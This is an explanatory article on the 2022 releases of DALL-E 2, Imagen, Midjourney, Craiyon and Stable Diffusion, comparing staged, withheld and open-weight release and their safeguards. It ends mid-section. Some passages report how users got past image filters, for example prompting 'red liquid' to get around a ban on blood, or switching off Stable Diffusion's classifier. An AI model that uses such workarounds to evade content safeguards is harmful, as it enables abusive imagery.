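# Imagen, Midjourney, Craiyon and Stable Diffusion during the staged release of DALL-E 2 in 2022

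## How OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in stages, April to September 2022

A text-to-image model is an AI system that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, announced its model DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. It first gave access to a small invited group, then widened access in stages until 28 September, when it let anyone sign up. OpenAI gave safety as its main reason for the slow release. During the same months, other developers built similar models. Some gave the public much freer access than OpenAI did, and others gave none.

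DALL-E 2 is a diffusion model, a type of model trained to remove random noise from images. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise step by step, guided by the prompt. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers it uses to generate images. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model.

A developer with a finished model can withhold it and publish only a paper and some sample pictures, as Google did with Imagen. It can also host the model on its own servers, where users send in prompts and get pictures back, and the developer can filter requests, ban users and change the rules. OpenAI hosted DALL-E 2, and the image services Midjourney and Craiyon worked similarly but let everyone in sooner. A third option is to publish the weights for download, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion in August 2022, but the developer can then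 no longer control or withdraw the model. Staged release, as OpenAI practised it, is a form of hosting in which the developer admits growing groups of users, watches for misuse and adjusts the safeguards.

*Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the two main parts of DALL-E 2, the prior and the decoder. Both rely on CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model that turns pictures and captions into comparable lists of numbers, called embeddings. The prior takes a caption and produces the embedding of a picture that would fit it. The decoder is a diffusion model that turns this embedding into an image of 64 by 64 pixels, and two further diffusion models enlarge the image to 256 and then 1,024 pixels a side. The decoder can also use the embedding of an existing photograph, so a user can upload a picture and ask for variations of it.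 Because of this feature, OpenAI needed a separate rule for faces in uploaded photographs.

### OpenAI's reason for going in steps

Ramesh and colleagues argued that the risks of such a model depend on how its maker deploys it, specifically on the training data, the guardrails, the place of deployment and who has access. OpenAI's case for stages adds that a developer learns much of what it needs to know only by watching people use the system. The company's product page, *DALL·E 2*, has the heading "Phased deployment based on learning". According to that page, OpenAI began with a few trusted users and slowly added more as it learned what the model could do and gained confidence in its safety systems. In a July post, OpenAI went further and called widening access itself part of responsible deployment, since it learns more about real use when more people have access. By September it was calling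 this method "iterative deployment".

OpenAI's staff made the same point more plainly. "There's a lot you can't predict," Miles Brundage, then the company's head of policy research, told Vox in *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). Sam Altman, the chief executive, spoke of a "feedback loop where AI and society can kind of co-develop" in Tiku's Washington Post article *AI can now create any image in seconds, bringing wonder and danger* (2022).

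In addition to the limits imposed for safety, testers in the preview could make only 50 images a day, to reduce the load on the servers, according to the NPR report *Surreal or too real?* (2022), which Michigan Public carried. The preview was meant to be temporary, and Altman said on the day of the announcement that OpenAI wanted to launch a product that summer, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's July article *OpenAI Is Opening DALL·E 2*.

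### April: about 200 invited users

In February 2022, before the announcement, OpenAI asked outside researchers to "red team" the model by looking for its flaws and ways to abuse it. Vox put their number at 23 and Tiku at about 25. They advised OpenAI to start with trusted users only, and it did. They also advised it to remove the ability to generate or upload photorealistic faces, because they feared harassment and bullying, but OpenAI declined. Mira Murati, who led the company's research, told Tiku that OpenAI needed to keep the feature to work out how to offer it safely. The company instead told testers not to share photorealistic faces on social media.

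OpenAI (2022) said the first group had 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. Vox reported about 400 users, including OpenAI's employees and board members, and said the group could use the pictures only for non-commercial purposes. "This is not a product," Murati said in The New York Times' *Meet DALL-E, the A.I. That Draws Anything at Your Command* (2022).

From the start, OpenAI used software to block prompts that seemed to break its content rules and had people review some of the generated images, as Kahn (2022) reported in *Move over, Photoshop*. It also put a watermark in one corner of every picture. The filters were crude. During a demonstration for The New York Times, the prompt "a pig with the head of a sheep" produced no picture, most likely because "pig" and "head" together triggered a filter against bullying.

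OpenAI had also filtered the training data, which affects what the model learns rather than which requests reach it. According to OpenAI's post on pre-training mitigations, staff collected a few hundred examples of violent and sexual images, and a few hundred harmless ones, and trained classifiers to tell them apart. They improved the classifiers by having people label the doubtful cases, then ran them on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. They set a strict threshold, preferring to lose good images rather than keep bad ones, because they considered it easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget. The filters removed roughly 5% of the data, and most of what they removed did not break the content policy.

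To test the effect of this filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, the predecessor of DALL-E 2, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit content, but also fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version already favoured men, and the filtered version produced almost only men. The filters had also reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in captions by 14%, compared with 6% for "man". OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in more sexualised settings, and that the classifiers themselves might be biased.

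Its remedy was to give some of the surviving images more weight in training. A further classifier estimated, for each image, how likely it was to come from the unfiltered set rather than the filtered one, and OpenAI multiplied the image's influence by

P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image).

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered set thus counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times, which makes up for similar images that the filter removed. With these weights, the change in frequency for "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1% in either direction. OpenAI called the caption count only a proxy for bias. The method is meant only to undo the filter's effect, so it doesn't correct any bias in the original data.

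The same post reports that earlier internal models had sometimes reproduced training images outright. In a test with 50,000 prompts from the training data, OpenAI found a few hundred such cases, all of them images with many near-duplicates in the data. It removed the near-duplicates, almost a quarter of the dataset, and found no copies when it repeated the test.

### May and June: up to 1,000 new users a week

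On 18 May OpenAI began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from its waitlist. Joanne Jang, DALL-E's product manager, gave the first figures on misuse in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022). Users had made more than 3 million images, and OpenAI's systems had flagged less than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared publicly as possible violations of the content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flagged images as violations, and OpenAI closed the accounts behind them.

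Together, the two percentages imply fewer than 15 confirmed violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. The Decoder applied the 0.05% to all 3 million images, but Jang had applied it only to images that were downloaded or shared. She did not say how many there were, so nobody outside the company could turn the rate into a count. The rate also covers only the violations that the systems caught. It is weak evidence of how a million strangers would behave, because it comes from a small group of chosen users who knew that OpenAI was watching.

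Jang also renewed the request not to share photorealistic images with faces, a restriction she believed had limited potential harm. In June, however, OpenAI began letting users post such images on social media, and Murati told Tiku that the company felt confident it could step in if things went wrong. The change applied to faces that the model had made up, while photographs of real people remained off limits.

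### July: a million invitations

Two days before the next expansion, OpenAI changed how DALL-E 2 depicts people. Early users had complained that the model showed chief executives and firefighters as white men and nurses as women. *OpenAI is ready to sell DALL-E to its first million customers* dates the change to 18 July. It applied when a prompt described a person without giving race or gender. OpenAI called it a technique "at the system level" and did not explain it further. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 179*, researchers experimenting with the tool noticed that it seemed to add words such as "black" and "female" to prompts without telling the user.

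OpenAI reported that users in an internal evaluation were "12x more likely to say" that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. DesignTAXI's *DALL-E AI Art Tool Opens For First Million On Waitlist* instead claimed that the model was 12 times more likely to generate such images, which is a different quantity. OpenAI's post does not give the number of users or the rate before the change, so the rise could have been from 1% to 12% or from 8% to 96%. The result also does not directly show whether the images reflected the diversity of the world's population more accurately, which was the stated aim.

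On 20 July OpenAI moved DALL-E 2 from research preview to beta and began inviting 1 million people from the waitlist over the following weeks. At 1,000 people a week, it would have added about 9,000 in the nine weeks since 18 May. Jang told NPR on the day the beta began, "We think that there are a lot of unknown unknowns," and said invitations would speed up as confidence grew.

OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) set out the terms. Each user got 50 free credits in the first month and 15 each month after that. One credit covered a prompt, which returned four images, or an edit or variation, which returned three. A further 115 credits cost $15, or about 3 cents an image. Users also received full commercial rights to their images, including the right to reprint and sell them. These rights also covered images made during the preview.

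The beta rules barred violent, adult and political content. The ban on political content covered even pictures of ballot boxes and protests. The system rejected uploads with realistic faces and attempts to create the likeness of public figures, and OpenAI said it had also used "advanced techniques" to keep the model from producing photorealistic faces of real people. Automated and human monitoring continued, and users who repeatedly tried to break the rules could lose their accounts.

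Some prompts and images got past these filters. OpenAI banned images of blood, but NPR found that a prompt for "red liquid" on a man's face gave much the same picture. In September Tiku uploaded and edited well-known photographs of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, and got realistic results for a prompt about protesters breaking down the gates of the White House. These few trials by journalists show that getting past the filters took no special skill, but not how often the filters failed.

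### September: real faces, and the end of the waitlist

OpenAI lifted its ban on uploading real faces in the week of 19 September, while access was still by invitation. Users could now edit a photograph of a person or ask for variations of it. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI lets DALL-E users upload and edit people's faces* (2022), the ban was meant to prevent deepfakes, fake images that show people doing things they never did. OpenAI told users it could lift the ban because it had improved its safeguards, with stronger filters against sexual, political and violent content, fewer false alarms, and "new detection and response techniques", according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022). OpenAI did not say what the new techniques were. It kept its ban on images of celebrities and politicians.

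On 28 September OpenAI removed the waitlist. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, according to the company's announcement, *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). Testers in April and early May had taken about six weeks to make 3 million. OpenAI said improved safety systems had made wider access possible. DALL-E 2 remained a beta, with the same prices and free credits, according to SiliconANGLE (2022). A timeline in OpenAI's announcement puts the preview in March and the beta in June, which conflicts with the dates on the company's posts from the time.

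Outside developers still could not build DALL-E 2 into their own apps, though OpenAI was testing an API with several customers. OpenAI released the API in public beta on 3 November. *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) reported more than 3 million users, who were creating over 4 million images a day. OpenAI kept the model's weights on its own servers throughout.

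## Google's Imagen withheld, Midjourney and Craiyon opened to everyone

In May 2022, as OpenAI began admitting people from the DALL-E 2 waitlist, Google announced Imagen, a text-to-image model that it rated above DALL-E 2, but gave the public no access to it. Saharia, Chan and colleagues at Google Research described the model in *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022). That summer, two much smaller developers gave the public access to their image generators. Midjourney, a lab of about ten people, opened its service to anyone with an account on the chat service Discord. Boris Dayma, a machine learning engineer, let anyone use a free imitation of OpenAI's first DALL-E; the imitation was later renamed Craiyon.

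### How Imagen works, and how Google rated it

Imagen is a diffusion model, like DALL-E 2, but it encodes prompts with T5-XXL, a large language model trained only on text, whereas DALL-E 2 relies on CLIP, which was trained on images paired with captions. Google's team left T5-XXL's weights unchanged while training the rest of the system. T5-XXL turns the prompt into a sequence of embeddings, which guide three diffusion models. As in DALL-E 2, the first makes an image of 64 by 64 pixels and the other two enlarge it to 1,024 by 1,024. The team found that using a bigger language model improved the images much more than using a bigger diffusion model did.

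To keep the picture close to the prompt, Imagen estimates the noise twice at each step, once with the prompt and once without it, and combines the two estimates:

combined estimate = w × (estimate with prompt) + (1 − w) × (estimate without prompt).

If w is 1, only the estimate with the prompt counts. A higher w exaggerates the difference the prompt makes, so the picture follows the words more closely. In earlier models, a high w also produced garish, unnatural colours. Saharia and colleagues traced this to pixel values that fell outside the range of the training images. At every step, they clipped the extreme values and scaled the rest back into range, which let them use a much higher w.

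Google's researchers compared Imagen with other models on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The usual score, FID, measures how much a model's images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Imagen scored 7.27 and DALL-E 2 scored 10.39, and neither model had been trained on COCO.

The team acknowledged that FID does not fully match what people see as quality, so they also wrote their own test, DrawBench. It has 200 prompts in 11 categories, covering things such as counting, positions, misspelt words and unlikely scenes ("A horse riding an astronaut"). For each prompt, raters saw eight images from each of two models. They chose the set with the better images and the set that fitted the prompt better, or said they had no preference. With 25 raters per category, Imagen came out ahead of DALL-E 2 on both questions. The comparison was not independent, because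 Google ran it and chose the prompts, though it took some from outside sources such as Reddit and OpenAI's paper on the first DALL-E. Google also did not screen out careless raters. Still, the result shows that Google believed it was withholding the stronger model.

### Google's reasons for withholding it

The first reason Saharia and colleagues gave for releasing neither Imagen's code nor a public demo was that people could use such models for harassment and misinformation. They recognised that outside audits would be valuable, and said they would look for a way to open the model that weighed this against "the risks of unrestricted open-access". OpenAI's preview already offered limited access, with invited users, filters and bans. Saharia and colleagues did not say why Google could not run something similar, so the risk of misuse better explains Google's decision to withhold the code than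 the lack of a small hosted trial.

Saharia and colleagues had a more specific worry about the training data. Google trained Imagen on about 460 million captioned images from its internal datasets and about 400 million from LAION-400M, a public list of captioned web images that the German non-profit LAION released in 2021. Google had filtered part of the data to remove pornography and toxic language, but an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes in LAION-400M. Saharia and colleagues said these findings informed their judgement that Imagen was "not suitable for public use at this time".

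Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, carried out that audit soon after the dataset came out. They typed ordinary words such as "Asian", "Aunty" and "Latina" into the search tool that LAION offered with the data. The results included images from pornographic websites, rape scenes and doctored pictures of female celebrities. The search tool might have favoured such images, so the team also searched the captions directly. Of the 34,516 entries with "Desi" (a word for people of South Asian origin) in the caption, 34% also had an explicit term in the caption or web address. The share was 28% for "Latina" and 16% for "Nun".

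Those percentages are rough. The list of explicit terms included "hot" and "adult", which also occur in innocent captions, and the auditors chose search words that had already given bad results, so the figures are a poor guide to the dataset as a whole. LAION had put the share of explicit material at under 1%. The audit is more damaging to LAION's labels, which were supposed to mark explicit images. Of the 11,782 "Desi" entries that the auditors' word search caught, LAION had labelled only 164 as explicit and 9,327 as unlikely to be explicit. A developer who relied on the labels to clean the data would have missed most of these entries.

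Google could in principle have cleaned the data and retrained the model, much as OpenAI had filtered the data for DALL-E 2. The company said on Google Research's *Imagen* page that it would not release the model "without further safeguards in place", which suggests it thought more work might solve the problem.

T5-XXL, the language model that Saharia and colleagues credited with Imagen's lead, was a further source of risk. It was trained on uncurated web text, and they expected Imagen to inherit its social biases. They did not measure how much of the bias in Imagen's pictures came from the language model.

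The Google team's own small tests had found biases in Imagen's images. The model tended to show people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when depicting people at work. The team also saw social and cultural biases in images of activities, events and objects. They gave no figures, and noted that researchers had done little work on measuring bias in text-to-image models. DALL-E 2's early users complained of similar stereotypes, but OpenAI kept admitting people while it worked on a fix.

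Imagen was also worse at drawing people than other subjects. In a test with 200 COCO captions, raters saw Imagen's picture beside the real photograph and chose the one that looked more real. They would have chosen perfect imitations half the time. They chose Imagen's pictures 39.5% of the time, and 43.9% when the team left out captions that mentioned people. The difference between the two rates is larger than the margins of error but not very large. Drawing people badly is also only a weak safety reason to withhold a model, since it makes the model less useful for faking them.

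Most of these concerns also applied to DALL-E 2, so they do not by themselves explain why the two companies acted differently. OpenAI thought it had to watch real users to learn what the risks were. Google's team wanted better data and better ways to measure bias before the public used the model. Google's approach spared people the early mistakes, but it also kept anyone from learning how the public would use or abuse Imagen.

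Google's paper still described the method in detail, including the design, the size of each part, the training settings, the number of chips used and sample code for the new techniques. Nearly half of the training data was already public. A well-funded team could have used this to build something close to Imagen, but an ordinary user could do nothing with it without the code, weights or a demo. Withholding the model therefore did more to stop casual misuse than to slow rival developers.

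Imagen's code and demo were still unreleased in January 2023, according to *A closer look at the A.I. apps taking over social media* (Kell, 2023). Google added a later model, Imagen 2, to its chatbot Bard in February 2024 and launched Imagen 4 in May 2025.

### Midjourney's open beta

Midjourney's founder, David Holz, previously ran Leap Motion, a company that made hand-tracking devices. Users reach Midjourney's model through Discord, where they type "/imagine" and a prompt into a channel. A bot replies with four small pictures, which they can enlarge or vary. The model stays on servers that Midjourney rents.

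Midjourney had also admitted users gradually at first. Holz's team started testing in September 2021, and Know Your Meme dates two further rounds of the beta to 17 April and 19 May 2022. The lab's public explanations for the slow pace were about capacity. *A.I.-Generated Art* (Schultz, 2022) reproduces an invitation email saying that the lab limited free trials "to expand the community sustainably". When Holz opened the service to everyone for a 24-hour trial, he told users, "We don't know if our servers are ready."

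Accounts differ on when Midjourney opened to everyone. According to Vice's *Inside Midjourney, The Generative Art AI That Rivals DALL-E*, the trial began on a Monday night and Midjourney opened fully that Wednesday. The article appeared the following week and describes OpenAI's paid plans as still to come, so it must predate 20 July, when OpenAI announced its prices. This fits Wednesday 13 July, and the beta was open by that date according to *The absolute beginners guide to Midjourney* (entrogames, 2022). PCWorld instead puts the 24-hour trial on 18 July, and mentions a later email from Holz telling testers that the beta was open to everyone. He probably sent it in the last week of July, when The Decoder's *Midjourney* reported an open beta and a new version of the model. Most likely, Midjourney opened fully on 13 July and made a second, more prominent announcement about two weeks later.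 Schultz still wrote of long waiting lists on 21 July, so some people on the list may not have known that they could already join.

New Midjourney users got about 25 free prompts. After that, $10 a month bought 200 prompts and $30 bought unlimited use, while companies with annual sales above $1 million had to pay $600 a year. A prompt on the $10 plan cost 5 cents, compared with 13 cents at OpenAI, and both returned four images. That was a bigger difference than The Decoder suggested when it called Midjourney slightly cheaper than DALL-E 2. Anyone who wanted to make images in bulk had to pay, which limited public use somewhat, although Midjourney did not present this as a safeguard.

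### How Midjourney policed its users

Holz explained the open design in The Verge's *‘An engine for the imagination’* on 2 August. In early tests, people on their own did not know what to ask for, so they requested a dog, then a pink dog, and then left. People in a group built on each other's ideas and got as far as an "Aztec space dog". Midjourney therefore made image-making social, and by August its Discord community had about a million members. Holz compared AI to water, in which people can drown but can also learn to swim, and thought banning AI made no more sense than banning water. He told PC Gamer, in *One day consoles will have a 'giant AI chip'*, that the aim was to "amplify the imaginative powers of the human species".

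The social design was also a large part of Midjourney's safety system. By default, everyone could see everyone else's pictures, with the maker's name attached. Holz told The Verge that this made people behave much better. His claim is plausible, but Midjourney gave no figures to support it, not even a rough count of violations like the one OpenAI had published in May. The deterrent was weakest for the people most determined to cause trouble, because users could pay to keep their images private. Holz said some had done so, spending a month making the most shocking pictures they could and then trying to post them on Twitter.

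Midjourney's rules banned adult content, gore and offensive images of public figures, among other things. Software blocked certain words, and the lab added to the list when it saw a problem. After users made realistic gore, Holz said, "we've banned every word within a mile of that". Vice found few explicit protections beyond this blocking and could not tell how well Midjourney would enforce its rules. According to a report carried by Prasashan, Holz told The Washington Post in September 2022 that the lab had 40 moderators in different countries, some of them paid. That was four times the lab's staff, but still a small number for a community of a million.

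Some of the rules depended on Holz's judgement. Stanley-Becker and Harwell reported in *Trump, the Pope and Yoda* that users could make pictures of Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin but not of Xi Jinping. Holz had written on Discord in 2022 that the lab wanted to "minimise drama", and that access for people in China mattered more than satire. To decide whether to allow pictures of women in bikinis, Holz gathered a group of women, who chose to allow the pictures as long as they stayed private to the user. Holz told Kell that Midjourney was "more the Disney of the space".

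Concerns about training data, a major reason Google withheld Imagen, did not stop Midjourney from opening to the public. Holz said the data came from "pretty much the internet", and the lab had no process yet for artists who wanted their work removed. It had published nothing about its datasets, so outsiders could not audit them as Birhane and colleagues had audited LAION-400M. On bias, Holz admitted that the model kept drawing the same woman's face, which users called "Miss Journey". One attempted fix removed the face but also broke requests for particular people, such as Arnold Schwarzenegger as Danny DeVito. For the time being, Holz said, users could add a word to the prompt to get whatever diversity they wanted.

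Holz relied on Midjourney's style to prevent deepfakes. The model would draw celebrities, but its pictures looked like paintings, and Holz thought it might take 100 hours to get a convincing photograph out of it. This was a fair point in August 2022, but only as long as the model didn't change. By the following spring, people were using Midjourney to make realistic pictures of Donald Trump under arrest and Pope Francis in a stylish coat, according to Stanley-Becker and Harwell. Because Midjourney had no waitlist, each improvement to the model reached a very large public at once.

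### Craiyon

Craiyon began as DALL-E Mini in July 2021, at a competition held by Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI had announced the first DALL-E earlier that year but kept it closed. Dayma, a consultant in Houston, read OpenAI's paper on it and tried to build something similar with a small team. They won the competition, and Dayma kept improving the model.

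Dayma started from an existing image compressor, VQGAN, and trained it further to turn a picture into a short sequence of numbers and back. The main model, which does not use diffusion, learns to generate such a sequence from a prompt, and the compressor turns it into a picture. DALL-E Mini had about 0.4 billion parameters, compared with roughly 5.5 billion for DALL-E 2, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *DALL·E Mini Won—But Now OpenAI Is About to Open DALL·E 2*.

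Craiyon produced smeared, misshapen faces. Dayma explained in Science Focus' *Dall-E mini* that the short sequences let the model learn faster but also caused many mistakes. The mistakes appeared throughout its images, but people overlook a misshapen tree and immediately notice an eye that is out of place.

Upgrades improved the pictures, and in early June 2022 the model went viral. People shared grids of nine images of subjects like Yoda robbing a liquor store. *Text-to-Image Goes Viral* put its output at around 50,000 images a day. DALL-E 2's testers had averaged about 70,000 a day in April and May, but if the 50,000 counts each grid of nine as one image, the model produced more than they did. Dayma made the software more efficient several times, but traffic grew again each time. "I could never keep up," he said. Craiyon had no waitlist, but a shortage of servers limited how much people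 could make with it.

Many users thought the model came from OpenAI. At OpenAI's request, Dayma changed the name to Craiyon, as Al-Sibai, in *Craiyon Dreams*, reported.

Craiyon had no filter when it went viral. According to Science Focus, some people used it to make racist images, extreme violence and scenes of real tragedies. Dayma told Al-Sibai that some of the results were "borderline a bit too crazy". But nobody could mistake the images, with their blurred faces, for photographs, and Dayma considered this an advantage because it made the model safer to open to everyone. The lack of realism protected against deception, but much less against the harm from racist or violent pictures, which can offend or hurt people without looking real.

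## Stable Diffusion and the publication of its weights

Stable Diffusion's developers put the text-to-image model's weights online for anyone to download on 22 August 2022, five weeks before OpenAI dropped the waitlist for DALL-E 2. The model ran on a good home graphics card, and its developers could not see how people used it there.

Stable Diffusion grew out of university research. Robin Rombach, of the CompVis group at LMU Munich, and Patrick Esser, of the video-editing company Runway, led the work. Stability AI, a British start-up run by the former hedge fund analyst Emad Mostaque, provided the computers. LAION provided the list of training images.

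Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) described latent diffusion, the method underlying Stable Diffusion, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* on 20 December 2021, more than three months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. CompVis published the code and weights of a first model on 21 December 2021 and of an updated one in April 2022, according to the High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025).

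The university group was short of computing power. Stability AI gave Rombach and a colleague access to a cluster of 4,000 high-end chips that it rented from Amazon. Björn Ommer, the professor who worked with Rombach on the research, said the extra computing power and training images made the model one of the most powerful of its kind.

Stable Diffusion also drew on research from the closed labs. In June 2022 Mostaque described the model to Amazon as an "Imagen variant", and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credited insights from DALL-E 2 and Imagen. Stable Diffusion used a version of CLIP, which OpenAI had released, to process prompts.

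### Why it ran on a home graphics card

An ordinary diffusion model processes the whole picture at every step. Rombach and colleagues noted that training the strongest earlier models could take 150 to 1,000 days on a single high-end chip. Much of that computation went into details too fine for people to notice.

They solved this by compressing the picture first. They trained an encoder network to shrink an image to a small grid of numbers, called its latent representation, and a decoder network to turn the grid back into an image that looks almost the same. The diffusion model is trained only on these grids and removes noise only from them. The decoder then runs once to produce the finished image.

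A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue:

512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers.

Stable Diffusion's encoder divides each side by 8 and keeps four values at each point of the grid:

64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers.

At every step, the diffusion model therefore handles 48 times fewer numbers (786,432 / 16,384). The saving in time and memory isn't exactly 48-fold, because the computer must also hold the model and run the decoder. DALL-E 2 and Imagen also began at 64 by 64, but they generated images in pixels, which further models then had to enlarge.

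On 10 August Stability AI said the model needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory and made a picture in a few seconds. The company's later announcement, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, put the expected figure at 6.9 gigabytes of memory, which many gaming graphics cards had. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, estimated the size of the weights at about 4.2 gigabytes. A shortage of servers had held back Craiyon and slowed Midjourney's opening, but people could run Stable Diffusion on their own machines.

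### From test to public release

Stability AI also staged its release, but moved much faster than OpenAI. It first admitted testers in waves through a Discord server. By 10 August, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, or about 170 each, while OpenAI had limited its preview testers to 50. LAION used early testers' ratings to pick out the more beautiful images for training.

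According to the Taipei Times (2022), Mostaque said he relied on several thousand developers and supporters, who debated on Discord when a release would be safe. Some of the project's partners worried about the consequences. On 8 August, Apolinário Passos, an engineer at Hugging Face, which would host the weights, pointed out in a chat that people could use the open model without its safeguards to make "horrible things" and post them as the work of Stable Diffusion. Passos suggested giving the open model a different name from Stability AI's filtered service, but the two kept the same name.

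On 10 August the group began giving the weights to researchers who asked for them. Just over a thousand got early access, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022). Mostaque was concerned about handing out copies early, and had written in a chat two weeks before, "don't trust model checkpoint proliferation ahead of launch". A checkpoint is a saved version of the weights.

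The weights then reportedly leaked on 4chan, an anonymous web forum, before the public release. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* is dated 17 August, a week after researchers got access, and does not identify who leaked them. DALL-E 2's early testers could not have leaked its weights, because OpenAI sent them only pictures.

By 21 August Stability AI had opened DreamStudio, a website where people could use the model on its servers. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022) reported that DreamStudio restricted sexual and violent prompts but that the downloadable model would not. Stability AI released the weights publicly on 22 August, 12 days after researchers first got access. OpenAI took almost six months to move DALL-E 2 from its first invited users to open sign-up, and it could still have closed access afterwards.

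Stability AI announced the public release, but the weights appeared on CompVis's pages at Hugging Face. The picture agency Getty Images later sued Stability AI for infringing its copyright and trade marks. In November 2025 the High Court of Justice found that Stability AI had funded, helped to develop and publicised the first version, but had not itself published it on those pages, so it was not directly liable for that release. Getty has appealed on copyright, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

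### The licence

The weights came with a licence and a safety filter as safeguards. The *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* licence (2022) allowed anyone to use, change and share the model, including for profit, but prohibited a list of harmful uses. It was adapted from the licence for BLOOM, an open language model, according to the RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*.

Attachment A of the licence forbade using the model to break the law, exploit or harm minors, spread verifiably false information to harm others, or defame or harass people. Willison also mentions bans on discrimination and giving medical advice. The licence did not ban nudity, gore, political images or pictures of celebrities as such, though OpenAI's rules banned all of them. A sexual fake of a real person could still violate the licence if it was harassment or broke local law.

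The terms required anyone who passed the model on to include the licence, and SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide* explains that the same restrictions apply to fine-tuned versions.

Enforcing the restrictions was harder. The licence for version 2.0, the *CreativeML Open RAIL++-M License*, states that they are meant to let the licensor act against misuse. For the first version, the named copyright owners, "Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser and contributors", would have had to find out about a breach, identify the user and take legal action. They might have managed this against a company selling a service built on the model, but were unlikely to manage it against an anonymous person at home. OpenAI, by contrast, could close a user's account. The victim of a fake was not a party to the licence and would usually have had to rely on ordinary law.

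CompVis called the weights "research artifacts" on its page and advised against using them in products or services without further safety measures. In its announcement of the same model, however, Stability AI spoke of billions of people making art with it.

### The safety filter

The second safeguard was a classifier, included by default in the software package, that checked finished images and removed those the user might not want. Stability AI told users they could readily adjust its settings, and ActuIA reported that they could also switch it off. The classifier was separate from the weights, so the model could produce the same images with or without it.

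The safety filter could keep people from seeing explicit pictures by accident, but it did little to stop those who wanted to make them. It also blocked many harmless images, which gave even well-meaning users a reason to turn it off. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski 2023) did not use the filter to measure inappropriate content, citing its high rate of false alarms.

### The training data

Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion captioned web images that LAION released on 31 March 2022. LAION-5B was the much larger successor to LAION-400M, whose contents Google gave as one reason for withholding Imagen.

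Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues report in *LAION-5B* that LAION's classifier flagged 3% of the images, about 175 million, as unsafe for work. Except for material it believed to be illegal, LAION labelled offensive images rather than removing them, so that researchers could study them and decide what to exclude. Schuhmann and colleagues warned that their classifiers would miss some harmful images. Birhane and colleagues' audit had already shown how many the labels on LAION-400M missed.

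Schuhmann and colleagues recommended LAION-5B only for academic research, and advised against using it in deployed systems without careful study of the models trained on it. Stable Diffusion was in public use less than five months after LAION released the data. Its makers acknowledged in the notes published with the first version that the dataset contained adult material. Google, aware of much the same problem, had decided not to release Imagen.

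Stable Diffusion's open training data made outside scrutiny easier. By 30 August, Willison and the writer Andy Baio had examined 12 million of the 2.3 billion images used in the first stage of training. Outsiders could not do the same for OpenAI's or Midjourney's models.

### What people did with the weights

Mostaque told TechCrunch that by 17 October DreamStudio had more than 1.5 million users, who had made over 170 million images. OpenAI had reported a similar number of users in late September. Stability AI also counted more than 200,000 downloads of the open version. These are the company's own figures, and downloads are a poor measure of use, since one copy can serve one person or a website with thousands of customers. Still, the figures suggest that many people used the model through a hosted service with restrictions, even though they could have downloaded it for free.

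The downloads mattered more for what programmers could build with them. Within a week of the release, Willison listed a free interface for running the model at home, instructions for Apple computers and a Photoshop plug-in still in development. Users could also give the model a crude drawing along with a prompt. One person used this to turn a few flat shapes into a detailed city under a glass dome. Willison had not managed to get that much control over composition from DALL-E. Another person ran a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* through the model frame by frame to make it look like 3D animation.

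People with the weights could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of new images. Google researchers published the best-known method, DreamBooth, in August 2022. It teaches a model a particular subject, such as someone's dog, from three to five photographs. It links the photographs to a rare word and also trains the model on ordinary pictures of dogs, so that the model does not start drawing every dog as that one. A prompt with the rare word can then put the same dog in new scenes.

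Google demonstrated DreamBooth on Imagen, which the public could not use. Within weeks, independent programmers had adapted the method to Stable Diffusion, whose weights were openly available. People could then make pictures of themselves, their pets or their products. The model could also learn the face of someone who was not in its training data, including a private person who had not consented.

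Before the official release, 4chan users reportedly used the leaked weights to make pornographic images of celebrities, according to the AI Incident Database. Two days after the release, Reddit banned three forums devoted to explicit images made with Stable Diffusion. The database entry rests on a single news report and gives no number of images, so it doesn't establish how common such abuse was, but it suggests that some people were ready to misuse the model as soon as they had it. OpenAI could estimate how many DALL-E 2 images broke its rules, but nobody could do this for Stable Diffusion images made on private computers.

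The collaborators also lost control over new versions. In October Runway published version 1.5, which the High Court of Justice described as unofficial. In the Hugging Face discussion *Legal issue(s)*, Runway responded to an intellectual property complaint by denying any breach and thanking Stability AI for donating the computing power.

### Version 2.0

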